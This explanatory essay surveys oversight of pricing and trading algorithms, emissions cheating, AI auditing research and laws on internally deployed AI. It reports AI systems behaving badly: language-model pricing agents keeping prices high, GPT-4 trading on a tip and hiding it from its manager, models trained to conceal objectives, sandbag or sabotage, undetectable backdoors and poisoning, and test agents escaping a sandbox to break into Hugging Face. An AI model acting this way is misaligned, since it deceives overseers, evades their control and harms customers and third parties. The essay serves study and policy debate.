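Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect in real prices. German petrol stations have to report every price change to the competition authority, but nobody publishes a list of stations that use pricing software. The researchers inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices, so they may have misclassified some. In their 2020 working paper, margins in places with two stations did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after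 both had adopted it, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. The researchers could detect this only because the prices were public, and drivers had no way of discovering it at the pump.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied the idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulations, several Q-learning traders have private information about what an asset is worth. A trader who buys heavily pushes up the price and reveals that information, so the traders earn more as a group if they all trade less aggressively. The programs learned to do so in two ways. When there was little random trading, they treated a sudden price movement as a sign that a rival had traded too heavily, and retaliated. When there was a lot, a few unlucky losses led them to avoid heavy trading, and they did not try it enough to learn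 that it was profitable. In both cases, their profits were above the competitive level and prices carried less information.

Critics question how much of this would happen outside a simulation. The programs in the 2020 study needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute, and the firm would bear the cost of the experiments throughout. Other researchers found that the high prices depend on how much the programs explore and on whether rivals use the same method. The German study is the best answer to these doubts because it found higher margins in a real market, but it can't show what the software was doing.

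### Language models as price setters

The objection about time doesn't apply to language models, because they don't start from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each saw recent prices and profits and could leave notes for itself. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Small differences in the instructions had a large effect. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more goods, but they were still above the competitive level. The models' notes suggested that they avoided undercutting each other partly to prevent a price war.

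Firms may also avoid competing by dividing up customers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models, each with a lasting memory, came to specialise in different products without communicating.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test. Two firms sell identical goods, so the cheaper one gets every customer, and theory predicts prices close to cost. The researchers paired seven conventional learning programs in every combination for ten million rounds, and the programs mostly behaved as predicted. Of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB, 20 ended in the competitive range, but two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum.

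The results for language models depended on how the researchers connected them to the market. Models that set a new price every round, after reading the full record of both firms' prices, could keep prices high. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and only occasionally issued a plan for the next rounds drifted towards competitive prices. When the researchers mixed the two types, one model sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost.

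An auditor who read only the model's name and instructions would miss these differences. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit has to cover the whole set-up, including the model's memory and whether it receives its rivals' prices.

It is still unclear how often real markets will look like these experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that researchers usually test near-identical agents against each other in very simple markets, whereas real firms use different models, instructions and data, and update their prices at different speeds. That variety could well make high prices harder to sustain. But there may be little variety if most sellers in a market buy the same pricing product.

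### Agreement and intent

US competition law allows high prices in themselves, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, forbids agreements between competitors. If two programs separately learn that price cuts are unprofitable, there may be no agreement, even though customers pay cartel prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a harder case, in which simple programs reach high prices without threatening to punish each other, so a court would struggle to say what either seller should have done differently.

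The law on market manipulation has a similar gap because it usually depends on what somebody intended. In spoofing, a common form of manipulation, a trader places large orders to mislead others and then withdraws them. US law defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A trading program might learn to profit by placing and cancelling orders without anyone at the firm having thought of it. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the firm's staff knew or wanted.

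Officials are applying the existing rules where they can. *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Daniel Glad of the Justice Department advised companies in September to know what data go into a pricing tool, where its recommendations go, and whether it pools competitors' private information. In July a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit alleging that Atlantic City hotels gave current private data to one pricing platform, knew that their competitors did too, and nearly always followed the platform's recommendations. The court decided only that the claim could proceed.

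### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that the software used private data from competing landlords to push up rents. Tenants knew their rent, but not that a neighbouring landlord's confidential figures had helped to set it. Comparing prices would not have helped them much if the building next door used the same software. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, had exposed the practice in October 2022.

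National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists allegations that RealPage's software had features to limit rent cuts and that the company hosted meetings where competing landlords shared sensitive information. These are fairly traditional signs of an agreement, so the case didn't depend on programs learning to collude by themselves.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. It agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, though it may still train its models on private data at least a year old. The Department of Justice also required it to accept a court-appointed monitor and to help with the case against the landlords. A judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon's (2026) *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage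 Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

Opponents and defenders of the industry both thought the settlement would change little. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* said it gave "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* tells landlords they can carry on mostly as before. The monitor is probably the most useful part of the settlement, because somebody outside the company will be able to check what data the software uses. A group of states is still suing RealPage and three landlords.

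Several states have passed new laws on pricing algorithms. California's, in force since January 2026, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone to follow its recommendations. It also lets plaintiffs proceed with a lawsuit without first ruling out that the firms acted independently, which helps those who can see a suspicious price but not the software behind it. New York restricts rent-setting software that coordinates landlords, and separately requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026) reports that a ban in Maryland has also taken effect and that 24 states are considering others.

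*Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (Terziev and Gulker, 2026) objects that a patchwork of vague state laws leaves firms unsure what they may do. The objection has some merit for shared data, since the hotel and RealPage cases suggest that the older law can already reach it. But California's law still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so it may not cover two gas stations whose separate programs each learned not to cut prices. A proposed class action by California drivers may soon test how far the law goes. *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP of using an AI pricing tool to inflate pump prices.

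### An AI trader that hid a tip

A program can also break the rules without involving a rival. In November 2023 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 run a simulated share portfolio. The model was told that the firm was doing badly and that its manager needed better results. A colleague then told it about an unannounced merger. It had been told that the firm did not allow trading on inside information, but it bought the shares in about three quarters of the runs. When the manager asked for its reasons, it usually hid the tip and attributed the trade to its own market analysis.

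Nobody had trained or told GPT-4 to cheat, but the researchers had designed the situation to tempt it, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The result shows that such behaviour was possible in 2023, but it can't be used to estimate how often a trading system would do it today. In 2024, economists at the Bank of Italy had about a dozen models each play the head of a failing financial firm who could secretly use customers' money to pay the firm's debts. Some models did so far more readily than others, so a finding about one model is weak evidence about another.

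The researchers at Apollo caught GPT-4 partly because it wrote down its reasoning in notes that its manager could not see. A firm might hope to police its trading and pricing agents by reading such notes. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested that idea on nine language models that set prices in competition with each other. They checked whether each model's stated reasoning matched what drove its prices and whether the model was honest about its aims. The model that colluded most was open about wanting to cooperate but misdescribed how it arrived at its prices. The model with the most accurate stated reasoning still charged more than the competitive price, so a supervisor might find nothing false in its notes even though customers were overpaying.

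### Recording every order

Regulators can also monitor what traders do, regardless of their intent. On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and officials took almost five months to work out what had happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded by ordering the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options. Regulators have been able to search the trading data since 2020.

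Combining records from different exchanges and brokers can reveal manipulation that none of them could see alone. Suppose a trader places large sell orders on one exchange to frighten the market, buys cheaply on a second exchange through another broker, and then cancels the sell orders. The first exchange sees only some cancelled orders and the second sees only an ordinary purchase, but the combined record shows that both happened within the same second.

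In December 2022 the SEC charged an employee of a large investment firm and a retired trader with a $47 million scheme uncovered using the audit trail. It said the employee tipped off the trader about the firm's big orders, and the trader bought or sold just ahead of them. Each order would have cost the firm's clients slightly more, and they had no way to notice. The SEC said the scheme had run since 2016, which suggests that catching it took both the new data and several years of suspicious trades.

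The audit trail would be less useful against the AI traders that Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated. Those traders profited by trading less heavily than competing traders would, and the audit trail has no record of orders that were never placed. It also doesn't cover rents, petrol or interest-rate benchmarks.

It has also cost far more than planned. A 2016 estimate put the running cost at $55.8 million a year, but the budget was over $248 million for 2025 and about $156 million for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026). *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the securities industry trade group SIFMA, blames poor governance. SIFMA wants the SEC to pay for the system out of its own budget, so that the SEC would have to justify the cost to Congress.

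The objection about privacy is harder to answer. The database covers millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, as the NSA's collection of phone records did, and it would be a tempting target for hackers. SEC commissioner Peirce set out her objections in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns* (2026). The exchanges have made one large concession, which is that since January 2026 their rules no longer require brokers to report customers' names, addresses, birth years or Social Security numbers, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* (2026). An investigator who finds a suspicious account now has to ask the broker whose it is. This slows investigations a little, but it lets officials search everybody's trades for signs of fraud without seeing whose trades they are.

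On 16 April 2026 the SEC opened a review of the whole system. The law firm Katten notes that the questions include whether to "eliminate the CAT in favor of developing a different audit trail". If the SEC eliminated the CAT before a replacement was ready, investigators would again have to request records from each exchange and broker separately, and they would need to suspect something first.

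## Systems that behave well only when tested

From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Regulators tested new models indoors on rollers, with a driver following a fixed pattern of speeds. The cars' software could recognise this test from readings such as the speed, how long the engine had been running, and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

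Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that about 482,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen later put the worldwide figure at about 11 million. Drivers noticed nothing wrong. Someone with asthma living beside a busy road might have had more attacks but could not have traced them to one make of car.

Official tests missed the cheating for about six years. Manufacturers had to test some cars that customers were already driving, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year, but neither set of tests showed a problem. More of the same tests would not have helped, because the cars met the emissions limit in the laboratory.

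### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, found the problem while hoping to show European legislators that low diesel emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by West Virginia University's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019). Evidence was growing that diesel cars in Europe were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. American limits were stricter, so the ICCT wanted to test cars sold in the United States. The CAFEE team, which did the work, had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

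In spring 2013, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three diesel cars fitted with portable equipment that measured the exhaust. One Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road too, so diesel engines in general were not the cause.

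These measurements did not prove that anyone had cheated, since a faulty part could have had the same effect. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen's engineers confessed on 3 September 2015, after regulators had made clear that they would not approve the next year's models without an explanation. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, they admitted to a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. Outsiders had measured the emissions in one spring, but regulators did not learn the cause until almost 16 months after the report.

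The EPA announced the violation on 18 September. A week later it told manufacturers that it might require extra tests to look for such software. A European Commission group was already adding road tests to the approval process a year before the scandal (ICCT, 2014). Road limits for new models took effect in September 2017, at first allowing 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Roadside measurements suggest that diesels approved under the new rules are much cleaner. But the road test also covers only set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and manufacturers have less reason to keep emissions low outside them.

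### Auditing games

Volkswagen's software used only a few sensor readings to detect emissions tests. A language model processes everything an auditor types, and some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each. An auditor therefore can't rule out problems with a model just because a test finds none.

Researchers measure auditors' skill with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit the errors of a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The training documents described invented quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. Claude learned to put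 chocolate where it didn't belong, and the researchers also trained it not to admit why. The flaw was fairly harmless, but a model with this objective tries to please its grader instead of its user.

Four teams had three days to find the objective. Three could examine the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and search its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. The successful teams combined studying the model's internal activity, searching the training data and testing its behaviour in conversation. One team's failure is weak evidence about the value of the extra access, because that team might have been unlucky.

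Later games used AI systems as the auditors, so researchers could repeat a game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to stick with an early idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The tools for examining internal activity and searching training data were again essential. Anthropic had used this puzzle while developing the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

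In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of flaws. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could make up to ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. On the hardest models to audit, its average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

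Access to the models' internal activity helped much less here than in the earlier game. It improved results on the easiest models but slightly worsened them on those with the stronger training against confession. This was partly because the investigator made poor use of good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A tool detected signs of competitive programming inside the model, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might well do better with the same tools.

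Auditors can also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners, examined sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AI companies use such tests to help decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the other three. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average.

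The auditors then had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They classified two correctly. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question reliably restored its full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not show which ones had been. A company that only wants to measure accurately what its models can do could train all of them this way without finding out whether any were sandbagging.

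Models that don't try to hide are easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to evade an audit. A researcher working with an automated auditor distinguished all three from two innocent models in under two hours. Only one of the three stood out in the automated auditor's summaries and scores. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging about 2,100 conversations obscured it. The researcher found that evidence by reading the worst conversations.

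These results justify some confidence that a company would notice a careless saboteur, but much less that it would notice a careful one. The success rates do not carry over directly to real models, because researchers planted all of these flaws on purpose. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training might be harder or easier to find.

### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation while otherwise behaving normally. People who rely on it would find this hard to notice, because each piece of advice might look reasonable.

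In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models with a crude loyalty of this kind. If a user already held extreme views that would benefit one politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did so in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger this behavior, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

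Auditors who could see only the models' outputs almost never found a model's loyalty to a particular politician. Five standard techniques failed every time when the auditors did not know which politician the model favoured, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. When they knew the politician, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%, from just 30 attempts.

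Trying every possibility soon becomes expensive. Suppose an auditor has a list of 200 politicians and 50 circumstances that might activate a loyalty, and holds 20 conversations for each combination:

200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 conversations

Someone or something then has to judge all of them, and the right politician may not be on the list. A tip from an insider who knew the name would narrow the search to 1,000 conversations.

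Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 random examples from each set of training data and rate how worrying each was. In the set where about 3% of examples taught the loyalty, the model gave its top rating to three examples, one of which did teach it, and that would be enough to start an investigation.

Random checks would be much less likely to catch rarer examples. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple back door (a hidden response to a particular trigger) in models of up to 13 billion weights. If the training data held 100 million documents, a random sample of 3,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the 250. An AI system could read all 100 million, but other research suggests that harmful training data can look innocent. The check also requires the developer to hand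 over the data it really used.

### Back doors that no efficient test can find

Better auditing tools may raise these success rates, but mathematicians have proved that no practical test can detect certain hidden flaws. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a back door, so that a tiny change to an application, such as in the last digits of the amount, guarantees approval. It can then sell this service to applicants. The bank tests the model on its own records and finds it accurate, because almost no ordinary application contains the right change.

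The proof compares the back-doored model with one from honest training. Let *T* be any efficient test that either flags a model as suspicious or passes it. The back door is undetectable if, for every such test,

Pr(*T* flags the back-doored model) − Pr(*T* flags the honest model) ≈ 0

A test that flags 3% of honest models and about 3% of back-doored ones is useless for telling them apart.

The first main result applies to any model that sorts inputs into categories, as long as the auditor sees only its outputs. The back door responds to a hidden digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding an input that sets off the back door is therefore as hard as forging a signature. The second result is stronger because it holds even if the auditor has the model's weights and all its training data. The dishonest company uses the right data and the right training method,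 and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The proof covers two fairly simple types of model and does not extend to today's large language models.

Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computer to solve, which is widely believed but unproved. Some of these are lattice problems, related to the ones behind post-quantum encryption. If somebody found a fast way to solve them, the guarantee for the back door would fail. Both results also assume that the wrongdoer controls the training.

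An outsider who can only slip bad examples into someone else's training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers back doors that enter a model only through the labels on such examples. If the training process can learn the hidden rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same process. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. The defender still has to get examples that set off the back door, which access to the weights does not provide.

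The guarantee that a back door will stay secret is strongest for the company that trains the model, much as Crypto AG was better placed than any outsider to rig its own machines. Cryptographers could at least see from Dual_EC's published design that a back door was possible, but a bank using a model with a hidden back door would see nothing to distinguish it from other models.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the danger that don't depend on detection. One is for the bank to control the training by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take much more computing than the training alone, and they are better suited to a supplier that only rents out computers than to one that also decides how to train the model.

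The bank could also try to disrupt the back door by adding small random changes to every application before the model processes it, which may spoil the hidden signal. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large a change the back door uses, and too much noise would make the model useless for honest applicants. A little extra training is not a reliable fix either, since some of these back doors survive it.

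A defender could also try to detect the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, conclude that this is statistically possible but computationally hard, meaning the necessary information exists but extracting it could take an impractical amount of computing. They report that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, reached much the same conclusion about a related problem.

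### What auditors get to see

How much an audit can find depends heavily on what the developer lets the auditor examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a model's outputs, to its internal workings, and to information about how the developer trained and uses it. An auditor who visits the developer's premises can also compare the developer's records with what staff do.

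| Access | What an auditor can do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | Put questions to the model and judge its answers | Misses behaviour that appears only in situations nobody thought to test |
| Internal workings | Study the model's internal activity and train it further | Results are hard to interpret and can cast suspicion on innocent models |
| Training records | Search the data, code and logs for the source of a behaviour | The developer controls the records, which may be incomplete or too large to read |
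| Site visits | Watch systems in use and question staff | Staff can mislead the visitor or prepare for the visit |

In the auditing games, training records were somewhat more useful than the other kinds of access. They helped expose the hidden objective in Claude and revealed the secret loyalty when conversation did not. Examining the models' internal workings had more mixed results. It helped in the first game, made little difference on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, and did not prevent the false accusations in the sandbagging game.

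Nobody in these games tested site visits, so the evidence about them comes from older kinds of oversight. Justice Department reviewers discovered the FBI's participants filter during a visit to a field office, after years of audits that relied on the search log. But British inspectors with access to MI5's files changed a correct finding because MI5 gave them false information. A visit is probably most useful for checking whether the records are complete, which an auditor who receives them by email can hardly do.

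Outside auditors have mostly had the weakest form of access. Before a model's release, they could generally see only its outputs, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes deeper access as "highly limited" and says that third-party access depends on the developer's discretion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models are also becoming harder to oversee.

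Developers have a serious reason to limit access, since anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Having auditors work on the company's own computers and take nothing away would reduce that risk but not remove it. Companies could also rely more on their own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites a professional standard that internal auditors should have access to all the records, systems, property and staff they need. Internal auditors would see more than most outsiders do, but they would work for the company they were checking.

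The West Virginia team could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission because anyone could rent or borrow one. Outsiders can similarly test a released AI model, at least through its outputs, but they need a company's permission to test a model it uses only internally. Even new laws that require some disclosure about unreleased models do not let the public test them.

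## Unreleased AI inside the companies that build it

AI companies use their own models before they release them. OpenAI's staff, for example, could use GPT-4 six months before the public could. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), calls this internal deployment and defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Some systems may never be released. The start-up Safe Superintelligence says its one product will be a safe superintelligence, so it presumably intends to keep every earlier model to itself.

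Internal use is growing quickly. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing by the company that Infobae reported on in October. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and outsiders know both figures only because Anthropic disclosed them.

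Outsiders learn about a released model because customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that none of this information exists for a model used only inside the company that developed it. Such a model may also be more dangerous, because staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal research agent may be able to change the company's code or start training new models.

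Suppose a social media company uses an unreleased model to study its users' private messages and learn what keeps each of them scrolling. The users might notice that they spend more time on the app, but they would not know that the model existed or that it had analyzed their messages.

### Runaway research and private power

Stix and colleagues worry about companies that automate AI research itself. A model that helps design its successor may make the successor better at designing the next model, and each version may replace the last before anyone has tested it properly. If one of them secretly pursued goals of its own, it could sabotage safety research or plant flaws in later models.

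They illustrate the speed with some arithmetic. Suppose that better algorithms normally let a company match last year's performance with a third of the computing. If AI researchers raise that yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, the time *t*, in years, that it takes to make an ordinary year's progress satisfies

9^*t* = 3, so *t* = 1/2

If AI models doubled the speed of a company's AI research, a year's progress would take six months. That might be manageable, but the better models could then speed up the work again. If progress ran at eight times its usual speed, a regulator who received reports every three months would miss two ordinary years of progress between reports.

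Power could also build up unnoticed. Outsiders can see a company building data centres, but they can't see it improving its software. In the report's most extreme scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers keep a superior model to themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion and military planning, and eventually to take over a government. A conspiracy on that scale would normally need many people, any of whom might talk. Project Shamrock lasted 30 years, and only two or three people in each telegraph company knew about it. A company that relied largely on AI workers could run a far bigger project with just as few people knowing.

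The coup scenario is much more speculative than automating research, which companies openly want to do. Sam Altman has set March 2028 as OpenAI's target for a "true automated AI researcher". But the same secrecy would also hide smaller abuses that don't require a great leap in technology, such as trading on customers' confidential data.

The report's main proposal is an oversight board for internal deployment. Before staff could use a powerful new model, the company would test it for dangerous abilities and for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The board would decide who could use the model and for what, and a technical team would enforce the limits. Selected outsiders, mainly government agencies, would receive the test results and the rules for using the model. Companies and governments would also agree in advance what to do in a disaster. The public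 would receive only a general description of the safeguards.

A board that the company appoints would have the same weakness as any internal auditor, so Stix and colleagues suggest filling it with outsiders or placing it within a government agency. They also suggest that governments could reward openness with energy supplies and better security. That might persuade companies to cooperate, but an agency that sees a powerful model early may want to exploit what it learns. The NSA's review of unreleased models already raises this problem.

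### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an uninvolved company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Staff had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computer system without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

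Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. According to KQED, the attackers had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The public learned who was responsible only on 21 July, when OpenAI came forward and identified the agents as its own.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a "months-long breakout" before the attack. Outsiders might not have heard about any of this if the agents hadn't broken into a company that was monitoring its own servers.

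In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). The company had concluded that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

### What California requires

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows how the attack could fall below that threshold.

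SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a report on each new model they deploy, including a summary of their risk assessments. But the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally.

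The law does address internal use in other ways. The developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how it reviews those risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law firm O'Melveny notes that violations can cost up to $1 million each.

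The public can read the framework but not the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The law lets officials send safety incident reports to legislators, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. According to CalMatters (2025), the incident reports that legislators receive may have trade secrets removed. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on incidents that does not name companies.

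Kwon and Casper criticise the law for leaving "extensively" undefined. A company could also assess a model in January, then train it on its own code and give it new tools every week, without any single change being large enough to prompt a new disclosure. By March the model might be very different from the one the company assessed. The state would receive only a summary, without the test data behind it, and the law gives officials no independent way to check whether the summary is accurate.

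There may be no summary, because the law requires companies to report "any" assessment of internal use but sets no minimum standard for one. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules can reward a company for testing less thoroughly, since it only has to report what it finds.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most hidden misuse. It covers only the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An executive who used an unreleased model to monitor critics or trade on customers' secrets would be supervising it, so the summary would not have to mention the misuse. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal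 government.

The rules on reporting incidents are similarly narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

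Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents had deceived the company or merely used every means available. Establishing that would take an investigation. It would be strange to require one before anyone has to file a report, since a report need only give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues are more favourable in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). They defend SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own safeguards while producing evidence for later laws, though they say California needs stronger independent assessment and fuller reporting of serious incidents. That seems a fair case for trusting companies to design their safeguards, but the law provides little means of verifying what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted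 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". In other words, SB 53 mostly provides fire-alarm oversight of activities that few outsiders can see, though it protects some insiders who might raise the alarm.

### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states require identical safety frameworks and public reports. New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer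 must also file a statement identifying itself and its owners before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state.

Kwon and Casper, who studied an earlier version of the act, found that it also required confidential quarterly summaries about internal use. They noted that officials can learn from registration which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. The final act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to use that power to define extensive internal use.

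Illinois has also passed a law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The law defines a critical safety incident the same way as the California and New York laws, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might fall outside all three.

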